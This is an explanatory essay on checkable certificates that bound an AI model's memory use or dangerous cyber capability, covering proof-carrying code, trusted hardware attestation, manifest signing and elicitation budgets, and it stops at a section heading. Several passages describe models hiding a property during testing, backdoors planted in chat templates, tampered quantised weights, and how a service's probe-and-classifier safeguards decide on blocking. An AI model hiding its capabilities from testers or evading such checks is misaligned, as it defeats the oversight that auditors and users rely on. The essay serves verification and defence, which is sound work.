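# Certificates that bound an AI model's resource use or dangerous capability

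## What a checkable bound on a model is

A certificate for an AI model is a limit on what the model needs or can do, together with evidence that an outsider can check. A company that downloads a language model to run on its own machines may want to know, before installing it, whether the model will fit in 80 gigabytes of memory and whether it can break into computer networks unaided. Finding out takes effort, and a serious study of a dangerous capability can take specialists months. Thousands of companies may download the same files. Most of them could not repeat the study, and it would be wasteful if they did. Whoever did the study could attach the result to the files, and each company would then need only a way to tell whether to believe it.

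The *artefact* is the set of model files: the weights (the numbers that training produces), the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces for the model, the configuration and, where stated, the code that runs the model. The *producer* makes the artefact and issues the certificate. The *recipient* relies on the certificate, and may be a customer, a downstream developer, an auditor or a regulator. A *certificate* consists of a bound, the identity of the artefact it applies to, and evidence for the bound. The *bound* is a limit that the producer claims some quantity will not exceed under stated conditions. The recipient tests the evidence with a *checker*, which may be a program or a written procedure.

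The *trusted base* of a certificate is everything that must be correct or honest for the certificate to be true once it has been accepted. Security engineers use a narrower version of the idea. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, defines a trusted computing base as the hardware, firmware and software in which a bug could break the security of a whole system. For a model certificate, the base often also includes people, such as the auditor who chose the tests.

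One practical reason to let a model's producer issue the certificate is that outsiders often cannot run the model. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit of whether later text can leak into a model's earlier outputs, could not load some models on ordinary hardware because they depend on compiled code that runs only on graphics processors. It concludes that the producer, who can run the model, is better placed to certify it. But the producer also has the most to gain from a flattering result, so the recipient has no reason to take its word, and the quality of the evidence matters more.

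### Expensive to find, cheap to check

In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a coded message as a challenge. Reading it required finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. This took more than 600 volunteers, with about 1,600 machines, six months in 1993 and 1994, but anyone can check their answer with a single multiplication.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives a general account of programs that return evidence that their outputs are correct. An ordinary program takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made $y$ wrong. A certifying program also returns a *witness* $w$, and a checker accepts $(x, y, w)$ only if $w$ proves that $y$ is right for $x$. The user has to trust only the checker, and does not need to know how the program found $y$ or whether the program has bugs. Checkers are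 usually much simpler than the programs they check, so it may be possible to formally prove a checker correct even when this cannot be done for the main program. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) develops a method for producing such proofs.

One of the techniques that McConnell and colleagues describe, duality in linear programming, produces bounds directly. Suppose a server holds $s$ short requests and $l$ long ones in memory at once. A short request takes 2 gigabytes and a long one 5. The scheduler admits at most 10 requests in total and at most 4 long ones. The producer claims that requests never take more than 32 gigabytes, and supplies two numbers as a witness: 2 and 3. The checker multiplies the first scheduling rule by 2 and the second by 3, and adds them:

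$$2(s+l) + 3l \;=\; 2s + 5l \;\le\; 2\cdot 10 + 3\cdot 4 \;=\; 32.$$

The expression in the middle is the memory in use, so the limit holds for every mix of requests the scheduler allows, and the checker doesn't have to try any of them. With a million rules instead of two, a solver may need hours to find good multipliers, but checking them still takes only multiplication and addition. A poor choice of multipliers makes the limit looser but still correct. For instance, the pair 5 and 0 proves a limit of 50 gigabytes.

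A convenient witness is not guaranteed to exist, however. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but also of many problems for which nobody had found one, and they called the search for a suitable certificate a still-developing art form. Researchers have made little progress in finding such certificates for what a language model can be made to do, which is why model certificates so often rest on other kinds of evidence.

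### Three kinds of evidence

The best evidence for a bound is a proof that derives it from the model's weights and code. In *Certified but Private* (2026), Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues prove that no small change to a given input can change the label a network assigns to it. Their implementation generates a proof in 5 minutes and checks it in 10 seconds, but it handles networks of only up to 2.9 million parameters, while language models commonly have billions. The recipient of such a proof still has to trust the checker and be sure that the formal statement expresses the bound they care about. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which describes shipping programs with proofs of their own safety, likewise relies on the simple algorithm that validates the proof and on the recipient's own safety policy.

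More commonly, the evidence concerns a test. A cryptographic proof or sealed hardware shows that a particular program, run on particular files, gave a particular result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes loading the model, the audit code and the test data into isolated hardware, running the benchmark there and publishing the signed result in a public registry. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks against Llama-3.1, an openly available model from Meta. This is better evidence than a developer's unsupported report, which, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), "provides very little confidence on its own". The recipient learns that the score is genuine, but not whether it amounts to a limit.

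Finally, a signature shows who vouches for a claim. Necula thought this a weak basis for trusting code because of its "dependency on personal authority", and trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. Some parts of a model certificate still have to rely on a signature. Whether testers tried hard enough, for example, is a judgement, and a document can only identify who made it.

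A certificate's bound can be false even when its test record and signatures are genuine. Suppose a producer claims that its model, even with a week of expert effort, can write working attacks on at most 5 of 100 vulnerable programs. Its evidence is one test in which the model was given each program with a plain prompt and succeeded on 3. Sealed hardware ran the test and signed a report of the files, test code and score. A respected auditor read the report and signed it too, and the recipient confirms that both signatures are genuine. Then a customer lets the model run each attempt, read the error messages and try again, and after two days it has succeeded on 40. Nobody cheated, but the test used only plain prompts, so it didn't show what the model could do with a week of expert effort.

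In their position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that a model which hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so good test results cannot set an upper limit on the hidden property. They restrict this argument to high-consequence claims and consider behavioural testing often adequate for narrow capability bounds. Relying on testing for those narrow bounds seems right only where the testers have some reason to think the model was showing what it could do.

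An audit can also find nothing because its instrument isn't working. *The Mask Is Not the Model* nearly published three false clean verdicts on models that had loaded in a degenerate state and so gave no signal. A check that took almost no extra effort, reusing 24 planted signals from the audit's own validation, caught the error. The paper advises that any audit reporting a negative result should show that its instrument was working on that specific artefact. Attestation can fail too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who controls the attestation system, or the training environment it signs for, can obtain a valid attestation for a poisoned training run.

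### The tools

A *hash* is a short string that a fixed public procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one. With a modern procedure, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a hash. A hash therefore identifies an exact set of weights, but it carries no information about how they behave. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild the program from its source and compare hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that this fails for AI models because differences in drivers and system software change the numerical results of training.

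A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. Zhong and colleagues say it must be *hiding*, meaning the value reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, meaning the producer cannot later present different data that match the value. A plain hash is not fully hiding, because anyone who can guess the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. A commitment usually mixes in a random secret to prevent this.

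A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone alters the message, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key to sign these exact bytes, but not that the message is true or that only the rightful holder has the key.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot publish its model's weights because they might expose patient records. The hospital would publish a commitment to the weights, then prove that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the bound. Such proofs are still slow to produce for large models.

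A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a processor that runs code in isolation and encrypts its memory so that other software on the machine cannot read it. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed report on the code it is running. According to ANSSI, the report contains a hash of the code and details of the processor, and the hardware signs it with a protected key that the chip's manufacturer has signed. The recipient follows the signatures back to the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and ANSSI judges the technology insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. These limits matter for model certificates because the machine may well be in the producer's own building.

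### What a bound ranges over

The same number can express very different claims, depending on the cases it covers. Write $q(M,x)$ for the quantity of interest when model $M$ receives input $x$, and $B$ for the limit. A bound over all inputs in a set $X$ is

$$q(M,x) \le B \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A single counterexample in $X$ refutes the bound. The choice of $X$ matters as much as the limit. In the work of Zhong and colleagues, $X$ contains the inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one chosen input, and the proof doesn't cover inputs further away.

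A bound over a test distribution $D$ is weaker. It allows violations but limits how often they occur:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,q(M,x) > B\,] \le \delta.$$

Sampling can support a bound on how often a model violates a limit. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still have about 3,000 violations daily. The calculation assumes that users' requests resemble the test set, but people trying to get around a limit do not choose their requests at random.

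For dangerous capabilities the relevant claim is usually about such people. It says that no procedure $A$ costing at most $b$ gets the model's score above the limit:

$$\text{score}(A, M) \le B \quad \text{for every } A \text{ with } \text{cost}(A) \le b.$$

Here $A$ may include clever prompts, added software tools or further training, and $b$ may measure money, expert hours, queries or computation. Trying to draw out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. Testers try a handful of procedures, and their best score is a lower bound on what the budget could achieve. An upper bound requires a further argument that others with the same budget would do little better. That assumption failed in the invented case above, when the customer broke the bound.

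Cryptographers make claims of the same form. Zhong and colleagues define a proof system as *sound* if no "computationally bounded prover" can forge a proof of a false statement. Cryptographers can usually base such claims on mathematical problems that have resisted attack for decades, but capability testers have no comparable foundation. A certificate therefore deserves suspicion if it omits the testers' budget or states one larger than they spent.

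### The verifiable-audits problem

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) distinguishes *assessment*, which evaluates a system's performance, capabilities or effects, from *verification*, which checks whether the system meets a stated requirement. Its open problems on verifiable audits include how developers, auditors, governments and users could confirm what an audit did and found when few of them may see the weights. They also include how anyone could verify that the model in service is the version that was audited.

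They saw two technical routes. Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm claimed properties and show that the weights used to answer a user match the audited ones, but they required too much computation for large models. The other route used trusted execution environments (TEEs). A developer would load the whole pipeline, including the processing before and after the model, into a cluster of secure machines. After the auditor finished, the cluster would issue a certificate identifying that pipeline, and a public registry would store it. Later, a user could request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. Any change to the pipeline would produce a mismatch.

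Reuel and colleagues listed several obstacles. Developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them. All evaluation and use would have to happen inside the secure machines, and the expense would limit the scheme to a few critical systems. Users would need a signal that takes no effort to check, like a browser's warning about an insecure website. It was also unclear whether the arrangement would stop an auditor from stealing the weights. A further limit is that matching certificates show only that the user is getting the pipeline the auditor examined, so the user must still rely on the auditor to judge whether it is safe.

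Later work has filled in parts of the plan. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype follows the TEE route closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would be one to four years before hardware could prove that the deployed model is the same as the evaluated model, and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. For services that offer no such hardware, *CertClaim* (2026) tries to determine from behaviour alone whether a provider is running the model it advertises. It found that existing methods either accuse honest providers who have made permitted changes to their deployment or miss models derived from the advertised one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still lists as research priorities confidential evaluation at scale, proof of how much computation went into training, and the detection of changes to a model.

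## How programs came to carry proofs of their resource use

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers built systems in which a program came with a proof about its behaviour, and the receiving machine checked the proof before running the program. The first proofs established memory safety, meaning that the program touches only the memory it is allowed to use. Later proofs established upper bounds on how much memory a program needs or how many steps it takes. This work covers every step from deriving a resource bound to checking it on someone else's machine. Recent proposals to certify adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) and single transformer blocks follow the same pattern.

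### A proof that travels with the code

An operating system's kernel has access to all of a computer's memory. Some tasks run faster if a user's code runs inside the kernel, but a bug there can crash the computer. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the kernel accept such code only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. They called this *proof-carrying code*.

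The recipient, here the kernel's designer, first publishes a *safety policy*. The policy states what will be true when the kernel calls the code and which rules a proof may use. It also includes a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, called the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program cannot break the policy.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with two neighbouring words for each user, a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both words, but may change the data word only when the tag is not zero. The kernel gives the code the tag's address, $a$, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. The user submits seven instructions that add one to the data word where this is allowed. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, adding a requirement for every read and write. Simplified a little, the result is

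$$\text{Pre}(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{readable}(a+8) \,\wedge\, \text{readable}(a+8-8) \,\wedge\, \big(\text{tag} \ne 0 \Rightarrow \text{writable}(a+8)\big),$$

where $\text{Pre}(a)$ is the kernel's promise about which words the code may read and write. The promise covers each requirement almost word for word. The only real step in the proof is showing that $a+8-8$ equals $a$ in the processor's 64-bit arithmetic.

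The producer finds a proof by any method it likes and puts it in the same file as the code. The recipient computes the formula itself from the code it received, then checks that the proof proves that formula. Altering the code usually changes the formula, so the proof no longer proves it. Any altered code that still passes the check is also safe. The checker was about five pages of C code, and it checked this example in 1.4 milliseconds.

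The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the producer, only the policy, the checker, the program that computes the formula, and a simplified model of the processor. Necula and Lee left caches, timing and interrupts out of that model because a complete description would have been hard to trust.

### Four packet filters

Their main experiment used packet filters, small routines that check whether each packet arriving from a network should go to a user's program. Necula and Lee wrote four by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so no filter could run forever. The file sizes below include the proof.

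| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the programmer sometimes had to add a new fact about arithmetic to the theorem prover first. Once checked, the filters ran with no further safety tests, about ten times faster than filters in an interpreted system used for comparison. For the fourth filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the university's network.

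Programs with loops were much harder to certify. Proving anything about a loop requires an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Necula and Lee certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, but they had to write its invariants by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, though theirs did not. Necula and Lee mentioned guarantees of resource use only as future work.

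### Working out a memory bound

Mobile Resource Guarantees, a three-year project at Edinburgh and Munich with European Commission funding, addressed resource use. *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* (Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues, 2005) considers, among other cases, the owner of a handheld device or smart card who wants to know that a downloaded program will fit in its memory. The usual solution is to monitor the program and stop it when it exceeds its limit, but this wastes the work already done and requires some way to recover.

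The project's programmers wrote in Camelot, a small language designed for the purpose. A Camelot program keeps its lists and trees on the *heap*, the part of memory from which a program requests space as it runs. Camelot divides this space into cells of equal size, one for each element of a list, and keeps a store of free cells. Creating an element uses a free cell. When a function takes a list apart and no longer needs it, the programmer can mark its cells for reuse.

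A function's type normally records what kind of data it takes and returns. In Camelot, the type also records how much memory the function needs, which might be 3 free cells plus 17 for each element of its input. The programmer doesn't have to supply these numbers. The analysis treats them as unknowns, collects the linear inequalities they must satisfy, and solves them.

One of the project's examples is small enough to work by hand. The program reads $n$ strings, converts them to numbers and sorts them. It uses a function `ins`, which inserts one number into a list that is already in order and reuses the old list's cells as it goes. Suppose `ins` needs $k$ free cells to start with. There are three cases:

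- The list is empty. `ins` creates one element, so $k \ge 1$.
- The new number belongs at the front. `ins` frees the first element's cell and creates two elements, so $k+1 \ge 2$.
- The new number belongs further along. `ins` frees the first cell, calls itself on the rest of the list, which takes $k$ cells, and creates one element to put the first number back. This requires $k+1 \ge k+1$, which always holds.

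The smallest solution is $k=1$, so inserting a number takes one free cell however long the list is.

The function `sort` sets aside the first number, sorts the rest, and then uses `ins` to insert the first number. It leaves the original list intact, so it frees no cells of its own. Suppose it needs $s$ cells per element, or $sn$ in total. Sorting the other $n-1$ numbers takes $s(n-1)$ cells, which leaves $s$ for `ins`. Since `ins` needs one, $s \ge 1$, and sorting takes $n$ cells. Converting the strings to a list of numbers takes another $n$. The whole program therefore needs at most

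$$n + n = 2n$$

free cells, or 2,000 for 1,000 strings, and the project's analysis gives the same answer. If `sort` reused the cells of its input, each step would free one cell, the inequality would become $s+1 \ge 1$, and sorting would take no extra memory at all.

### From types to a proof

The recipient gets *bytecode*, the low-level instructions that a Java virtual machine runs, rather than the original Camelot program. A recipient who doesn't trust the compiler can't rely on types worked out for the original program. The project's compiler therefore produced bytecode in a restricted style called Grail, from which the recipient could recover enough structure to check a proof about the instructions it was going to run. The project also proved that a Grail program gives the same results and uses the same time and memory whether it is read as a functional program or as a list of instructions.

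Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees Evaluation Paper*, explain how types become proofs using a simpler system in which cells are never reused. An expression has type $n$ if it creates at most $n$ cells. A variable has type 0 and a new list element has type 1. When one expression runs after another, their costs add up:

$$\frac{e_1 : m \qquad e_2 : n}{\text{let } x = e_1 \text{ in } e_2 \;:\; m+n}$$

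The rule means that if both statements above the line are true, so is the one below it. For each typing rule, the project proved a matching rule about bytecode. In these rules, $e : n$ means that the heap has at most $n$ more cells after $e$ runs than before. To produce a certificate, the compiler goes through the typing and replaces each rule with its counterpart. The only new facts to check are inequalities between numbers, because the proofs of the rules already cover memory.

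The project had first tried a method closer to Necula and Lee's, generating formulas from the code and using an automatic prover to prove them. Aspinall and colleagues report that this was too naive, because the formulas were too complicated for the prover and proving them required further facts, such as that two lists do not overlap in memory. Sannella and colleagues concluded that generating certificates automatically depends on carrying information about the program's structure down from the original language.

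The certificates were 22–32% of the size of the code. Checking them required Isabelle, a general-purpose theorem prover far too large for most small devices, though Aspinall and colleagues expected that a checker built only for this logic could be much smaller. The recipient did not have to trust the program's author, but did have to trust Isabelle, the virtual machine, and the formal description of what each instruction does and what resources it uses. The memory proofs covered only runs that finish, and the project developed a separate logic for proving that a program does finish. *A proof-carrying-code infrastructure for resources* (Loidl, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2009) presented the complete chain, which infers a linear memory bound, generates the certificate and lets the recipient check it independently.

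### Fitting a bound to the recipient's machine

A producer cannot know the limits of every machine that will run its program. Aspinall and MacKenzie (2006), in *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, let the producer prove a formula and the recipient set a number. In their example, a method called `calc` takes two positive integers and needs at most

$$16 + 42m + 9mn$$

bytecode instructions. A recipient promises to call it only with values below 10 and allows 2,000 instructions. The formula never decreases as $m$ or $n$ grows, so the recipient need only try the largest case, $m=n=9$, which gives 1,123. The recipient can do this before checking the proof, and can reject an unsuitable program without checking it at all. Aspinall and MacKenzie also considered letting recipients demand formulas of their own instead of fixed numbers, but concluded that comparing two arbitrary formulas appeared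 infeasible.

Some costs depend on the recipient's machine. `calc`, which simulates dice throws, calls a random-number function that the machine provides, and the formula holds only if that function takes at most 20 instructions. The producer can leave the function's cost in the proof as a named assumption, and the recipient must then supply a proven value for it. An instruction count also doesn't give the running time. Aspinall and MacKenzie still needed experiments on particular machines to calibrate their cost model, and Sannella and colleagues found execution time significantly harder to model than memory use.

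### Shipping the result of an analysis

A certificate can be the result of a program analysis instead of a proof in formal logic, as in *Abstraction-Carrying Code* by Albert, Puebla and Hermenegildo. Their analyser runs a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. For a loop that starts with $x=0$ and adds 2 on each pass, the analyser might begin with the description "zero", find after one pass that $x$ can also be 2, and widen the description to "even". Another pass leaves this description unchanged, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Such a description is called a *fixpoint*, and it holds however often the loop runs.

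Finding a fixpoint for a large program can take many passes, but a recipient who is given one can check it in a single pass. If that pass changes the description, the recipient rejects the certificate. A dishonest producer who sent "zero" for the loop above would fail this check. The analyser also finds the invariants, which avoids the problem Necula and Lee had with them.

In the first experiment, which covered 20 logic programs, checking was on average only 1.6 times as fast as the original analysis. The speedup for individual programs ranged from almost none to more than fourfold. The certificates averaged 1.44 times the size of the source code. These tests concerned how a program's variables receive and share values, and Albert and colleagues expected larger gains for other properties. The recipient still has to trust the code that works with the descriptions, such as the part that applies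 the rule that an even number plus 2 is even.

Hermenegildo, Albert and colleagues, in *Abstraction Carrying Code and Resource-Awareness*, applied the method to running costs. Their example reverses a list in an inefficient way, by reversing everything after the first element and then attaching that element to the end. They count procedure calls. Attaching something to the end of a list of length $x$ takes $x+1$ calls, so the cost $C(n)$ of reversing $n$ elements satisfies

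$$C(0) = 1, \qquad C(n) = C(n-1) + n + 1.$$

The analyser solves this equation and puts the solution, $C(n) = 0.5n^2 + 1.5n + 1$, into the certificate. Solving such equations can be difficult, but the recipient only has to substitute the formula back in:

$$0.5(n-1)^2 + 1.5(n-1) + 1 + n + 1 \;=\; 0.5n^2 + 1.5n + 1.$$

The formula also gives 1 when $n=0$, so it is correct. Reversing 100 elements takes 5,151 calls. The analysis shows that the formula is also a lower limit, so a recipient that accepts only programs whose number of calls grows in proportion to the input size can be certain that this program doesn't meet the requirement.

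### What carries over to neural networks

All these systems start from an exact description of what each instruction does, and those that bound resources also specify how much of the resource it uses. They certify precisely defined properties, such as "creates at most $2n$ cells", and depend on programs with a structure that a proof can follow. No method can decide every question about a program's resource use, so the tools reject some programs that would stay within the limit. A Camelot programmer could rewrite a rejected program until the analysis accepted it. The automatic memory bounds had to be linear in the input, and they covered only a simple language in which functions could not take other functions as inputs.

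Memory and operation counts for a neural network meet these conditions well. In a standard language model, one pass through the network is a sequence of matrix operations whose sizes follow from the configuration and the length of the text. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the ordinary way takes 16,777,216 multiplications, whatever weights the matrix contains. The resource use of successive operations adds up, as in the rule for `let`. Generating text repeats the pass for each new piece of text, so a limit on the output's length limits the number of passes. Some quantities grow with the square of the text's length, which the formulas of Aspinall and MacKenzie and of Hermenegildo and colleagues already allow. Resource use still depends on the recipient's machine. Two programs can run the same weights with different amounts of working memory, so the certificate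 has to specify the program or state an assumption about it.

A dangerous capability meets the first condition but fails the others. The weights and code determine the model's outputs, apart from small numerical differences between machines and any deliberate randomness. But no one has a formal definition of "can break into computer networks unaided" to use in place of "creates at most $2n$ cells". A score on a fixed set of tasks is a precise property, but a bound on that score still has to hold for all the elicitation that a budget allows. The proof could include an assumption about the random-number function in `calc` because the function's resource use was a single number, but no comparable number exists for what a skilled person might contribute while working with a model.

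There is also no known rule for working out what a network can do from limits on what its layers can do. Limits on cell creation can be added, so two parts of a program that create at most $m$ and $n$ cells together create at most $m+n$. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve performance, not to make proofs easier. A developer whose model fails a capability analysis cannot do what the Camelot programmer did, because nobody knows how to build a capable language model in a form that makes such a limit provable.

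## Writing the claim and tying it to a model file

A model may stay within a limit on memory use or dangerous capability in one set-up and exceed it in another, so the certificate has to describe the set-up in enough detail for someone else to recreate it.

### A certificate with two claims

Larch-8B is an invented model whose producer publishes its 8 billion weights for anyone to download. Its certificate contains one claim about memory and one about cyber capability. In the form below, tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and scaffolding is software that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results.

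| Field | Memory claim | Cyber claim |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Larch-8B 1.0, root hash 5e1c…a97b: weights, tokenizer, chat template, configuration, inference code | Same files |
| Quantity and unit | Peak graphics-processor memory, in gigabytes of $10^9$ bytes | Share of vulnerable programs for which the model writes an attack that reads a secret file, in per cent |
| Limit | 22 | 20 |
| Inputs covered | Any text, one request at a time | C programs from a named public collection, each with its source code and an input that crashes it |
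| Numerical precision | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Context and output limits | 32,768 tokens, prompt and output together | 32,768 tokens at a time, any number of turns within the budget |
| Tools and scaffolding | None | Command line, compiler and debugger; no internet and no other AI model |
| Safeguards | None running | Off, with the model's trained refusals removed |
| Elicitation budget | Not needed: the limit covers every input | 200 expert hours and 50,000 dollars of computing, including further training |
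| Confidence level | Not statistical | 95% for the choice of programs; judgement for the rest |
| Evidence | Calculation, with a script that repeats it | Test logs and report |
| Analyst | The producer | A named testing firm |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Expiry | None | 1 March 2027 |
| Revocation address | A fixed page on the producer's website | A fixed page on the testing firm's website |

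The producer reached 22 gigabytes by adding up the memory for the weights, for the results the model stores as it processes text, and for working space. For the cyber limit, the testing firm tried its strongest set-up on 100 programs picked at random from the collection, and the model broke 6. The true rate could be as high as 11.5%, at 95% confidence. The firm raised the limit to 20% in case somebody with the same budget finds a better method. That further increase is a judgement, with no statistical calculation to support it.

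### What goes wrong when a field is missing

Missing details in the memory claim lead to simple errors. Some software counts a gigabyte as $2^{30}$ bytes, which would raise the limit by 1.6 billion bytes. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 32 gigabytes if a program loads them at 32 bits. Longer texts and simultaneous requests also take more memory, because the model stores separate results for each request.

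A certificate can hide a large difference between models, depending on which quantity it bounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a model looks for flaws in open-source programs and tries to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 caused at least a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, taking over the program's control flow, on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. A certificate that counted only crashes would make the two models look about equally dangerous.

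Results also depend on the inputs and the test environment. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic gave the model known crashes to start from and left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so the figure does not apply to a complete browser.

Scaffolding can change a score even if the model doesn't change. In a test on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic allowed 300 turns per attempt and counted how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit the model completed. The average was 11.80, and it rose to 12.61 when the software prompted the model to keep trying each time it stopped early. For another test, Anthropic reported results for two hours and six hours separately. A recipient who doesn't know which tools and budget a test used can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or an early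 stop.

The analyst's name lets a recipient see whether the producer assessed its own model, and the date shows which attack methods the analyst could have known about. The memory calculation stays correct as long as the files and the program that runs them don't change, but the cyber claim can become false without any change to the files, because people find better ways to use a model. The cyber claim therefore needs an expiry date. If somebody breaks 40% of the programs within the budget next month, the firm also needs a place to announce that it has withdrawn the claim, because the files will still match their hash.

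### The weights or the guarded service

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is available to the public and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives access only to vetted users.

During each request to Fable, a probe examines the model's internal activity and flags anything that looks related to cyber work. A separate AI classifier then examines the flagged traffic, and both results determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic therefore left Fable out of its cyber results and reported results for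 Mythos with all safeguards off.

A limit set just above the scores of Opus 4.8 could hold for Fable as a service but be far too low for its weights, and a hash of the weights could not distinguish the two claims. A certificate for the service must also identify the probe, the classifier, the fallback model and the interface, and must lapse when Anthropic changes any of them. Anthropic changed the safeguards for this release to allow more searches for flaws in source code than Fable 5 did. A claim about the service also depends on how well the safeguards resist attack, and Anthropic describes them as extremely difficult, but not impossible, to overcome. Such a claim does not cover what a thief could do with the weights.

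Writing "Mythos 5.1" in the artefact field would still be ambiguous, because the product has some safeguards and the cyber tests ran with none. For a test on influence campaigns, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. The certificate therefore needs to list which safeguards were on. For Larch-8B, only a claim about the model with safeguards off is useful, because anyone who downloads the files can run them without a filter and train away the model's refusals.

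### What to hash

The same weights can behave differently when the files around them change. The tokenizer converts text to numbers, and if someone swapped the numbers for "allow" and "deny", the model would process each word as the other. The chat template arranges instructions and messages into the text the model receives, so an attacker could edit it to insert a hidden instruction into every conversation. The configuration sets, among other things, how the model represents word positions. The inference code controls how much memory is reserved and may run tools or filters.

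Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite existing attacks that plant a backdoor in the chat template and leave the weights untouched. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents another attack of this kind. It describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people go on editing templates and configuration files. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

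The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a *manifest*, a list of all the model's files with a hash for each. In CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the producer puts the list into a standard form and can then hash the list itself to get a single *root hash* for the whole model. If $H$ is the hash procedure and the files are $f_1$ to $f_n$, one way to compute it is

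$$R = H\big(\text{name}_1, H(f_1), \;\ldots,\; \text{name}_n, H(f_n)\big).$$

A change to any file therefore changes $R$. Hashing the files separately also lets a computer hash many at once, and lets a recipient who uses only some of the files check just those.

The recipient should also check that the folder contains no extra files. Sigstore's *Releases* page for an open-source signing tool describes an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. With that option on, all the listed files can match even if the inference program also loads an unsigned file.

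### Compressed copies

Many people who run open models at home use a *quantised* copy, in which each weight is stored in fewer bits. The quantised file has a different hash from the original, and often a different publisher, so a signature on the original weights doesn't help someone who downloads the copy. Whoever makes the copy could sign it, but that would show only who published it, not that they made it faithfully from the original.

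A third party could repeat the compression and compare hashes, but Liu and Tsai found that publishers rarely disclose enough to do this. They examined 198 popular repositories offering models in GGUF, a format for running models locally. None recorded the build environment, which includes details such as the compiler and processor type. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced only one by following the published descriptions. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact format used for each group of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors.

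Accepting a copy merely because it is close to the original is unsafe, even though honest rebuilds differ only slightly from each other. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a single token. These changes passed all the statistical tests they had used to distinguish tampering from honest variation.

They recommend that whoever makes the compressed copy sign a manifest containing the hash of the original weights, the compression recipe, the calibration data, the build environment, and the other components, such as the tokenizer and template. The calibration data has to be the exact file, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same source text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different. An exact rebuild establishes where the copy came from, but applying Larch-8B's 16-bit cyber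 limit to a 4-bit copy would still need a separate argument.

### What a signature establishes

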